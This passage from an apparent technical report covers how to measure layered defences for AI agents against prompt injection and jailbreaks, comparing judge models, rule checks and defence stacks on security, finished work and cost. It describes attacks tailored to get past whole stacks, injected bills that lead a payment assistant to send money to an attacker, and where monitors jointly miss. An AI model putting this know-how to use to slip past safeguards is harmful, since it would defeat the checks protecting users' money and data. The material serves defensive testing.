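|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 1.69 |

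A stack with fewer equivalent layers can be safer. GPT-5.5 and Opus together missed slightly fewer dangerous actions than the rules and Opus did, with 1.40 equivalent layers against 2.06. GPT-5.5 missed only eight by itself under this scoring, and Opus caught just two of those, so the pair's low joint miss rate came mainly from GPT-5.5. A tester should use the joint miss rate to judge how much gets through, and the number of equivalent layers to judge how much of the protection comes from combining layers.

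The pattern of overlap was more stable than the individual miss rates. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models, using Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 5. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, while Opus's rose from 59 to 72. When review counted as a miss, pairs of judges still scored between 1.20 and 1.37, and the rules paired with one judge scored between 1.88 and 2.18.

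### What a new layer adds

A developer deciding whether to add a layer needs to know its marginal coverage, the share of all attacks that the existing stack misses but the new layer catches. This equals the joint miss rate without the layer minus the joint miss rate with it.

Yang measured the marginal coverage of four additions to a stack of three judges. The three judges come from a set of four, which gives four possible stacks. The last column adds up the newly caught actions across all four stacks, so the same action can count more than once. These figures count review as a miss.

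| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Newly caught actions, four stacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with extra patterns for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the average judge had nearly the same miss rate, but adding the rules caught about four times as many extra dangerous actions as adding another judge. For example, all three Claude judges missed 32 of the same dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rules caught 28.

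The extra cloud patterns cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but did not improve any of the four stacks. Almost all the actions they newly caught had already been caught by all four judges. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 20% reduction in missed attacks, but a customer who already used three of these judges would have seen no benefit. The patterns might still help a customer who used the rules alone.

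The 50-pattern list missed most attacks and still added some coverage, but far less than the full rules did, so a high miss rate isn't a reason to choose a layer. A layer is useful if it catches attacks that the existing stack misses, and testing it alone doesn't show whether it does.

Marginal coverage also depends on what is already in the stack. A second copy of the rules would add nothing, because it would miss the same actions as the first. Developers should therefore measure marginal coverage again whenever they replace another layer, and weigh it against any extra false alarms and lost work.

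### Attacks sent to a person

The "review" verdict makes it hard to say what counts as a miss. The layer has helped to stop an attack if someone checks the action and rejects it, but not if nobody is available and the software lets the action through.

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, compared with 3 for the rules and between 2 and 17 for the other judges. Yang therefore calculated every result under both definitions, and five conclusions changed.

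| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and another judge | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

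Yang describes all five changes as reversals, although some are changes of degree. Counting review as a catch favoured GPT-5.5 in all five, making it by far the most accurate judge and the one that appeared to overlap least with the others. When review counted as a miss, its accuracy and overlap were ordinary.

GPT-5.5's φ was low partly because the maximum possible φ falls when miss rates differ. With review counted as a catch, φ was 0.25 between GPT-5.5 and Opus and 0.43 between Haiku and Opus. But the highest possible φ for GPT-5.5 and Opus was only 0.35, so theirs was about 72% of the maximum. A tester who divided φ by its maximum would have seen that GPT-5.5 was a less unusual judge than the undivided φ suggested.

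A deployment's miss rate usually lies between the figures given by the two definitions and depends on how often the reviewer approves dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 allowed or only warned about 8 dangerous actions and sent 47 to review. If a reviewer approved a quarter of those 47, about 20 of the 560 would go ahead, a miss rate of 3.5%. The study had no human reviewers, so it did not measure the approval rate.

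Several layers may also send actions to the same person. If two judges flag the same suspicious payment for review, the assistant's user makes one decision, not two independent ones. A tester should record blocked, reviewed and allowed actions separately, and apply the measured approval rate once to each reviewed action.

### Three ways to measure overlap under attack

Yang's examples were fixed, so nobody revised them to get past the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks in their August 2026 study, but they studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce harmful content. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model: two filters that look for unusual text, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that compares answers to altered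 copies of the prompt.

They distinguish three quantities that testers often confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability** is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each.
- **Failure on the same input** is whether both safeguards fail when they receive an identical prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for the joint miss rate.
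- **Success against the assembled stack** is how often an attacker succeeds when attacking all the safeguards together.

The results can differ because the same harmful request might get past each safeguard with a different prompt. For example, one prompt might get it past a filter that looks for garbled text, and another might get it past the guard model. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that request, but there may be no single prompt that gets past both.

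#### Shared vulnerability and the control without safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a search program to write attacks for 100 harmful requests, running a separate search against each safeguard, and repeated the whole process three times. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

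As a control, they compared repeated attacks on the model with no safeguards. The average φ between two runs was 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, but by no more than 0.026, while the three control estimates differed from one another by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that any two safeguards' failures were more correlated than the shared attack and requests would explain.

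Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to exploit than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average φ for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

That percentage doesn't hold in other settings. It was 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more often, and 48% on Vicuna with another attack method. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measured difficulty and whether review counted as a miss. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human raters disagreed and found that it explained only about 7% of his main panel's shortfall. Difficulty can clearly make layers fail together, but these studies give different estimates of how much of the overlap it explains.

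#### Failure on the same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. One of the text filters and one of the probes had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Both passed on the model's own answers, so they failed on the same prompts as the unprotected model. Two other safeguards blocked so few prompts that they failed on almost the same ones.

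Running the unprotected model on the same prompts shows that the filter and the probe were both inactive. A tester who calculated only φ might have concluded that they detect the same features. Comparison with the unprotected model also matters for safeguards that do block prompts. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, so its results still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

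#### Success against the assembled stack

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled safeguards. They tested the stack both with and without the guard model, because the guard blocked so much that it hid any effect from the others. Without it, six safeguards remained. There are several ways to predict the attack success rate against those six:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
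| Count requests that succeeded against all six in separate attacks | 47% |
| Use the strongest single safeguard | 65% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57% |

Multiplying the safeguards' published attack success rates, as this report does, gives far too low an estimate of the success rate against all of them combined. Counting the requests that succeeded against every safeguard accounts for some of the overlap in what they miss, but the estimate is still too low. Adding five safeguards to the strongest one lowered the attack success rate by only about seven percentage points.

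Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Random variation in the attack search could also explain much of it. Each run without safeguards succeeded on about 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. The counting method would therefore show seven percentage points of protection from two safeguards that did nothing. Its predictions for four pairs of safeguards were too low by a similar 6.7 to 8.7 points. With six separate searches, the error should be larger.

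The attack success rate was 2.3% with the guard model and the other six safeguards together, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone. That difference is too small to show that the other six added anything. The guard's strength also depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the harmful requests instead, the attack success rate against the guard rose from 3% to 19%, even though this attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts.

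These results come from two small, older models and don't cover prompt injection. Yang's study is closer to the bill-paying assistant but doesn't include an adaptive attacker. Neither study measures how often an attacker who revises injections would get past both a filter and a containment layer.

An attacker could succeed more often than the average joint miss rate suggests by finding one of the seven actions that both the rules and Opus missed and using it repeatedly. The four-layer stack tested by Chen and colleagues shows a similar risk, since its perfect record did not hold against attacks written with the stack in mind.

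### Measuring overlap in a new stack

To measure overlap on fixed attacks, a tester should send every attack to every layer, even if an earlier layer would normally stop it. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the later layers would have caught it. The tester should also run the same attacks on the unprotected agent to identify those that would have failed anyway.

For each attack, the tester should record each layer's verdict, the model version that gave it and whether the agent took the harmful action. In Yang's test, a different version of Opus from the one requested handled 50 of 112 batches, which affected some collections more than others. The tester should also hide from the layers any notes that reveal the answer. In one collection, counting a "review" verdict as a miss, the DeepSeek judge missed seven dangerous actions, but none when it also received descriptions written for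 human readers.

The tester can then count joint misses directly instead of multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. Good stacks have few joint misses, so the test needs many attacks. In the 129 dangerous actions that Yang's project used to tune the rules, the rules had no joint misses with any of the judges. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

Some layers can't be tested separately in this way because they depend on each other. A filter that cleans a bill changes what the payment check receives, and the mediator that Singh and Srinivasa tested sent whatever the guard approved. The tester has to run such layers in their deployed order and check what finally reaches the bank or the outside server.

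The last step is to let an attacker revise attacks against all the layers together. The same attacker should get an equal number of attempts against the strongest layer alone and against the unprotected agent, with each test repeated several times to show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing the full set of layers with the strongest one shows whether the others make a successful attack less likely.

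## Comparing whole stacks on security, finished work and cost

A stack can stop more attacks than any single layer in it and still be a poor choice, because it may also block the user's work or make every task slow and expensive. A developer choosing a stack for the bill-paying assistant has to compare whole stacks on security, finished work, speed and cost, then decide how much of one to give up for another.

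### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester should use the same agent, tasks and attacks for every configuration, and give an adaptive attacker the same budget against each one. The configurations to test are no defence, each layer alone, the full stack, and the full stack minus each layer in turn, which makes ten for a four-layer stack. Testing every combination of the four layers takes 16 configurations, which is worth the extra runs if layers might interfere with one another.

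The agent has to stay the same because a layer's effect can depend on the model. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on teams of agents running a simulated nuclear control room. One comparison added a safety adviser that ran on the same model as the rest of the team. With GPT-5.4-mini, the adviser cut the share of successful attack sessions from 20.8% to 1.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the rise could be chance. The difference between the adviser's effects on the two models is harder to explain by chance, although the attacker also wrote different messages for each model.

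A change of model can also look like an effect of the defence. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of defences for an agent's memory in ordinary use. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to one defence, but the defended runs had used a different model from the undefended ones. Switching the model without adding any defence accounted for 2.9 of those points.

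The order of the layers matters too, because each layer can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same safeguards in a different order as a different system that has to be tested separately.

The results should include these measures before any overall score:

- Benign utility and utility under attack.
- Attack success rate (ASR) for fixed and adaptive attacks, with the number of attempts.
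- Harmful effects and how severe they were.
- Time and tokens per task, including the layers' own calls to language models.
- Requests for approval per task.

### Thirteen defences in 66 configurations

Chen and colleagues built DefenseComposer to run 13 defences in the same agent. They tested 66 configurations on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash: no defence, each defence alone, and 52 stacks of two to four layers. Each configuration had 40 benign runs and 240 attacked runs. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 26,222 runs.

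Their best-known pair combines Delimiters, which marks where outside text begins and ends, with ToolFilter, which limits which tools the agent can use. The four-layer stack they examined most closely combines Spotlighting, which marks outside text in another way; PromptArmor and CommandSans, which both clean tool outputs; and TaskShield, which checks each proposed tool call against the user's request.

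| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Time per benign run | Tokens per benign run | Tokens per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 15.2 s | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 22.6 s | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 934.7 s | 3.03 | 4.8 |
| Four layers | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 10.8 s | 3.14 | 50 |

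Token figures are relative to running with no defence. The last column shows the tokens used in all benign runs divided by the number of tasks the agent finished.

Most of the four-layer stack's runs failed early, which is the only reason it looks faster than no defence. It used about 50 times as many tokens per finished task as the undefended agent. The two-layer stack used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, probably because ToolFilter shortens the list of tools the model has to read.

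The separate results didn't predict how well the pair would work. Delimiters alone had a benign utility of 92.5% and an ASR of 11.2%, while ToolFilter alone had a benign utility of 52.5% and an ASR of 4.2%. Together, they had a lower ASR than either had alone and completed far more tasks than ToolFilter alone.

The 66 configurations cover only a small share of the 19,045 ordered stacks of up to four layers that the 13 defences could form. Chen and colleagues took them from five four-layer stacks and the smaller stacks within them. No two of the 66 contain the same layers in a different order, so the evidence on order comes from separate experiments on individual tasks.

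### Removing one layer at a time

Chen and colleagues tested every smaller version of the four-layer stack, so their results show what each layer does alone and how the stack performs without it.

| Layer | Alone: benign utility | Alone: ASR | Stack without it: benign utility | Stack without it: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
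| TaskShield | 57.5% | 0.8% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% | 8.8% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

With any single layer, the agent finished more than half of its benign tasks, so no layer alone explains why it finished only 5.0% with the full stack. Removing CommandSans from the stack raised that share to 57.5% and let through one more attack out of 240. TaskShield provided most of the protection, since only 0.8% of attacks succeeded with TaskShield alone.

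When two layers catch the same attacks, removing just one can make it look as if that layer adds little, so the tester also needs each layer's result on its own.

Removing a component can also show that it matters mainly for one type of attack, which an average over attack types would hide. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a defence with three checks on an agent's actions. Without the check on whether an action suits the task, the ASR for injections in the user's prompt rose to 38.95%. Removing the check on untrusted data mainly affected indirect injections, raising their ASR to 13.33%.

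Some components do more to help the agent finish legitimate tasks than to stop attacks. In *Kairos*, fixed rules leave some actions for a language model to decide. When the experimenters refused all of those actions instead, benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable change in the attack success rate. A tester who looked only at attacks might have removed that model to save money.

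### How layers disrupted one another

To find out why the four-layer stack failed on benign tasks, three of the DefenseComposer researchers compared its 38 failed runs with runs of smaller stacks on the same tasks. Six of the failures also occurred with a single layer, 30 came from interactions between layers, and the cause of the other two was unclear. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call.

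The interactions fell into three groups:

- **Lost information.** A user asked the agent to send a message beginning with "Congrats". A paraphrasing layer changed this to "Congratulations", so the agent sent the wrong text. In another task, TaskShield blocked a message to the largest Slack channel because it had not received the membership lists that showed which channel was largest.
- **Incompatible order.** CommandSans ignores very short texts, but Spotlighting adds a marker that makes them longer. When the user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me", CommandSans removed "Help" as a command and the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans first solved the problem.
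- **Changes to the wrong text.** Spotlighting also added its marker to a file's ID number. The agent passed the altered number to a tool, which could not find the file. Leaving ID numbers unmarked fixed this.

Chen and colleagues repaired the four-layer stack by recording where each piece of cleaned text came from. Benign utility rose from 5.0% to 35.0%, and no fixed attack succeeded, but the repaired stack still completed less than half as many tasks as the two-layer one. In another stack, which combined Delimiters, ToolFilter and CommandSans, restoring the boundary markers after cleaning cut the attack success rate from 3.3% to zero.

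They also turned their repairs into 11 general rules and gave these to Codex, a coding agent, which repaired six other two-layer stacks. Average benign utility was 66.7% before repair, 85.4% when Codex had only the source code, and 100% when it had the rules. Each stack had only eight benign tasks. No attack had succeeded before the repairs, so the test could detect only a large loss of protection.

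The 5.0% also depends partly on the model. The unrepaired four-layer stack completed 47.5% of benign tasks on Qwen-Max and 50.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It still ranked below the two-layer stack on both models, but by a much smaller margin.

### Attacks written for the complete stack

The fixed attacks suggested that the four-layer stack was at least slightly safer. Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for three complete stacks, using what they knew about the layers and their order. They ran 100 attacks against each stack and repeated them with no defence.

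| Stack | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Four layers | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-layer stack finished fewer tasks than the two-layer stack but had the same ASR, 8.0%, so the extra layers added no visible protection. With 100 runs each, the 95% interval for both rates is about 4% to 15%, and a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

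The last column matters because each stack was tested against different attacks. TaskShield and CommandSans had the highest ASR, but the attacks used to test them were much more effective against the undefended agent. They prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the four-layer stack prevented fewer than half. Comparing only the ASRs of 8.0% and 11.0% would suggest the opposite ranking.

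Fixed attacks were also a poor guide to how the four-layer stack would behave under tailored ones. Under fixed attacks, the agent never made a call that could change anything outside itself. Under tailored attacks, it made such a call, or the exact attack succeeded, in 39% of runs, compared with 31% for the two-layer stack.

### When one stack is better on every measure

A tester can set filters to the same false-alarm rate and then compare them, but whole stacks rarely have a single setting to adjust. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study based on crowd-sourced attacks, notes that it is hard to make different defences equally restrictive before comparing them. Testers can avoid this problem by checking whether one stack dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one.

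Adding CommandSans to the two-layer stack lowered benign utility from 77.5% to 50.0% and utility under attack from 75.0% to 49.6%. It also raised the attack success rate from 0.4% to 3.3%. The three-layer stack took about four times as long and used four times as many tokens. The two-layer stack did better than this unrepaired three-layer one on all five measures, so a developer who cares only about these can reject the larger stack without deciding how much each measure matters.

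The result depends on which measures the comparison includes. On the broader measure of harm, which counts any call that can change outside state, the two-layer stack scored 47.9% and the three-layer stack 33.3%. With that measure included, neither stack dominates. Including it may be too generous to the three-layer stack, since a stack can lower that figure by blocking useful work.

Dominance also does not settle the choice between the two-layer stack and no defence. The two-layer stack had a much lower ASR and higher utility under attack, but its benign utility was 2.5 percentage points lower, a difference of one task out of 40. A tester should check whether the gap persists in a larger sample before treating it as a real trade-off.

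### Working out a weighted score

When neither stack dominates, the developer has to decide how many failed tasks are worth accepting to prevent one successful attack. Let a be the share of tasks that come under attack and L the harm from a successful attack, measured in failed tasks. With BU for benign utility and UA for utility under attack, the average cost per task is:

cost = (1 − a)(1 − BU) + a(1 − UA) + a × ASR × L

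The first two terms count unfinished tasks, and the last counts harm from attacks. If 1% of tasks come under attack, the results for 100,000 tasks are:

| Configuration | Failed tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20,162 | 133 |
| Two layers | 22,525 | 4 |
| Four layers | 94,979 | 0 |

The two-layer stack fails 2,363 more tasks than no defence and prevents 129 attacks, so it is the better choice if a successful attack does more harm than about 18 failed tasks (2,363 / 129). The four-layer stack fails another 72,454 tasks and prevents four more attacks, so it is better than the two-layer stack only if an attack does more harm than about 18,000 failed tasks.

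Suppose a failed task costs the assistant's user $2 in lost time. The two-layer stack is then worth using if the average theft exceeds about $37. The four-layer stack is worth using only if the average theft exceeds about $36,000, far more than the $8,000 in the earlier example's account.

Under the tailored attacks, both stacks have an ASR of 8.0%, so the extra layers prevent no attacks and the four-layer stack is worse than the two-layer stack at any value of L. The threshold for the two-layer stack rises from 18 to about 24 failed tasks if we use the 18.0% ASR measured without a defence and leave utility unchanged. The true threshold may be lower, because attacks tailored to an undefended agent would probably succeed more than 18.0% of the time.

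The threshold of 18 is much less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues later doubled the number of runs, and benign utility was 78.8% without a defence and 70.0% with the two-layer stack. The combined results give a threshold of about 69. On other models, the stack lowered benign utility by 15 percentage points. Counting only failures in benign tasks, this gives a threshold of about 120 on Qwen-Max and about 1,900 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the undefended ASR was already only 0.8%.

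The threshold depends just as much on the share of tasks that are attacked. With the original results, it rises from 18 to about 190 if one task in 1,000 is attacked, and falls below 1 if one task in ten is. Developers rarely know this share, so they should calculate the threshold for several plausible values.

A comparison of only three configurations can also leave out better options. Applied to the fixed-attack results for all 66, the formula never selects the four-layer stack:

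| Cost of a successful attack, in failed tasks | Configuration with the lowest cost |
|---|---|
| Up to about 105 | Delimiters alone |
| About 105 to 290 | Delimiters and CommandSans |
| About 290 to 4,400 | Delimiters and ToolFilter |
| Above about 4,400 | PIGuard and ToolFilter |

PIGuard and ToolFilter also had an ASR of zero but completed 60.0% of benign tasks, so they would be a better choice than the four-layer stack for someone willing to leave many tasks unfinished. These ranges are only a starting point, because the best results among 66 configurations with 40 benign runs each are likely to have benefited from chance. The leading candidates need retesting with new tasks and adaptive attacks.

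### The case for and against one combined score

Some benchmarks combine utility and security without asking what an attack costs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced Net Resilient Performance (NRP) to measure how well an agent balances the two:

NRP = benign utility × (1 − ASR)

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) uses the same name for a different formula. It replaces benign utility with utility under attack, because performance without attacks may not carry over to a hostile environment. The table applies both formulas to results from Chen and colleagues.

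| Configuration | ASR | NRP with benign utility | NRP with utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 82.1 | 42.9 |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| Four layers | 0.0% | 5.0 | 7.1 |

The four-layer stack scores very low on both versions, which is the main argument for combining the measures. An agent that does nothing can't score well just because attacks fail. Calculating the score doesn't require guessing costs or how often attacks occur, so it can help narrow down a long list of models.

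The version of NRP that uses benign utility ranks Delimiters first, even though one attack in nine succeeded against it. When NRP is calculated with utility under attack instead, Delimiters ranks below using no defence at all. A reader who knows only that a product has a high NRP could therefore misjudge it.

Multiplying the measures also involves an assumption about harm. The first formula gives the expected share of useful tasks if every task comes under attack and a successful attack cancels the value of one task. This greatly understates the harm when an assistant can empty a bank account. In *Kairos*, which uses NRP as its main measure, the undefended agent scores 43.8 and CaMeL 37.9, although attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without a defence and 0.2% with CaMeL. If 1% of tasks come under attack, CaMeL scores higher on the weighted formula once a successful attack does more harm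 than about 95 failed tasks.

The second formula gives the share of attacked runs in which the agent both finishes the task and resists the attack only if those two outcomes are independent, and often they aren't. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, found that the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks. A tester can avoid assuming independence by directly counting the runs with both good outcomes, as AgentDojo's original definition of utility under attack does.

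An overall score can also hide which attacks work. Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models, and the attack success rate ranged only from 8.7% to 12.1%. Yet 50 of the sessions succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. Attacks that impersonated the plant manager succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 5.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

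A weighted score has some of the same limitations, but readers can see its assumptions and change them. It is best to publish the separate measures first, then the weighted score with the chosen values of a and L.

### Which controls cover which risks

A stack may also have to cover several kinds of risk. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, studied five of the ten risk categories that the security organisation OWASP lists for language-model applications. A scanner sent several variations of 17 fixed attack prompts or requests to small simulated applications. The table counts the responses that revealed a weakness.

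| Risk | No defence | Refusal filter | Usage limits | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Disclosure of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncontrolled resource use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The refusal filter looks for known attack phrases. The usage limits cap answer length, restrict the choice of model and allow five requests per second. The full stack combines both with a login for the tool list and a filter that removes personal data and credentials.

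The breakdown is more useful than the totals because it shows what a developer would lose by leaving out a control. But the usage limits appear to stop jailbreaks and leaks because the scanner happened to send its requests quickly from one address, which led the application to refuse many of them. In a separate test that sent 60 prompts slowly enough to avoid the limit, the usage limits blocked none.

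The full stack blocked 10% of those 60 prompts and 2% of paraphrased versions, the same rates as the refusal filter alone, partly because its other controls act at other points, for example by editing the answer. But the stack blocked only 20% of the jailbreak prompts, which the filter was meant to catch, and 5% after paraphrasing. A perfect result on 17 known attacks was therefore weak evidence of protection, and Maiorano declines to turn it into a coverage score.

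The simulated applications had no ordinary tasks to complete, so the study doesn't measure lost utility. It also can't separate the effect of each added control from interactions between controls, since it tested only two groups of them separately. For example, removing the login from the full stack would have shown directly whether the login was what blocked access to the tool list.

### Delay and token cost

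The delay a stack adds depends mostly on how often its layers call a language model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a four-layer defence for a team of agents. Signing a message takes 3 milliseconds and cleaning it takes 12, so 15 messages add 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a 4.8-second workflow. This figure excludes a monitor that runs in the background without adding delay.

TaskShield and CommandSans, in contrast, took more than 15 minutes per benign run. Some of that time may be due to the model provider rather than the defences, because providers slow down customers who send many requests. Bhowmik therefore reports tokens instead of time. Users still experience the delay, so a tester should report both tokens and time, and say how many requests ran at once.

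A defence can also cost more to run under attack. The language model in *Kairos* increased token use by 17.7% in benign runs and by 33.6% in attacked ones, because the fixed rules left more decisions to it during attacks. An attacker could therefore raise the operator's costs by sending many suspicious emails, even if no theft succeeds.

Bhowmik's study most clearly measures the drawbacks of stacking defences when nobody attacks. The agent stored facts from long conversations and later answered questions about them. Two defences used fixed rules, one to search for known injection phrases and the other to check who had supplied the text. The other two used a language model, either to screen each message before the agent stored anything or to judge each memory when the agent retrieved it. The agent answered 255 questions per repeat, with three repeats for each configuration.

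| Defence | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 0% | +0.7 |
| Source check | 0% | +0.8 |
| Message screening | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Memory check | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5% | +4.7 |

The token overheads were additive, and no configuration showed a detectable loss of accuracy. The 4.7-point gains are probably not real benefits, because blocking even one message changes which facts the agent stores afterwards. Accuracy in one conversation also rose by 9 points with a defence that never blocked anything.

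The memory check withheld relevant memories, another problem that accuracy alone did not show. Used alone, the check withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. Reviewers examined a sample of 50 withheld memories and found a good reason to withhold only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases, but a task that depended on a single fact, such as a payee's account number, might suffer more.

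These layers probably interfered with one another so little because they rarely acted. The phrase search and source check never blocked anything, and the source check couldn't have, because the data didn't record where messages came from. DefenseComposer's layers, which often rewrote text or blocked actions, were much more likely to disrupt one another. Bhowmik also tested no attacks, so the results don't show how much protection the stack provides in return for the 4.5%.

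### Comparing layers that act at different points

A filter, a tool scanner and a payment check have different detection rates by design, because each counts something different. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web agents, partly addresses this problem with a conditional rate. For each stage of a run, it calculates the share of attacks that the agent's defences stop there, excluding attacks stopped earlier and those that failed because the agent wasn't capable enough.

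This rate helps show where attacks stop, but it doesn't rank the layers fairly. A late layer receives only the attacks that earlier layers missed, which may be the hardest ones. Moving that layer earlier could raise its rate without preventing any more harm.

It is better to test every layer against the same attacks and compare the final outcomes. Suppose 1,000 emails contain injections, and 100 of them would make an undefended assistant send money to an attacker. A filter flags 900 of the emails, but the 100 it misses include 60 of the dangerous ones, because those look most like ordinary bills. A payment check, used alone, stops 80 of the 100 thefts. The filter has the higher detection rate, 90% compared with 80%, but it lets through 60 thefts while the check lets through 20.

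The tester then runs both together. If 15 thefts succeed, adding the filter to the check prevents five more, and adding the check to the filter prevents 45. The same comparison on harmless tasks shows how many of them each addition stops. If the filter stops 50 in every 1,000 and the check stops ten, the filter would be hard to justify as a defence against theft. It could still be worth keeping if it prevents other harm, such as false information in the assistant's answers.

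This way of measuring also lets us compare blocking an action with recovering from an attack, which a detection rate would not distinguish. In *AgentVisor*, utility under indirect attack was 13.33% when the system only blocked suspicious requests, and 66.67% when it removed the attacker's part and let the agent continue.

The same test can measure tool vetting if it starts before installation. The tester offers the assistant a malicious calendar add-on, installs it only if the scanner approves it, and then runs the user's tasks. If the installed add-on leaks an invitation, the run counts as harmful, whatever the scanner's overall detection rate. If the scanner rejects a harmless add-on, every task that needs a calendar counts as unfinished, as it would if a filter had blocked the calendar's output.
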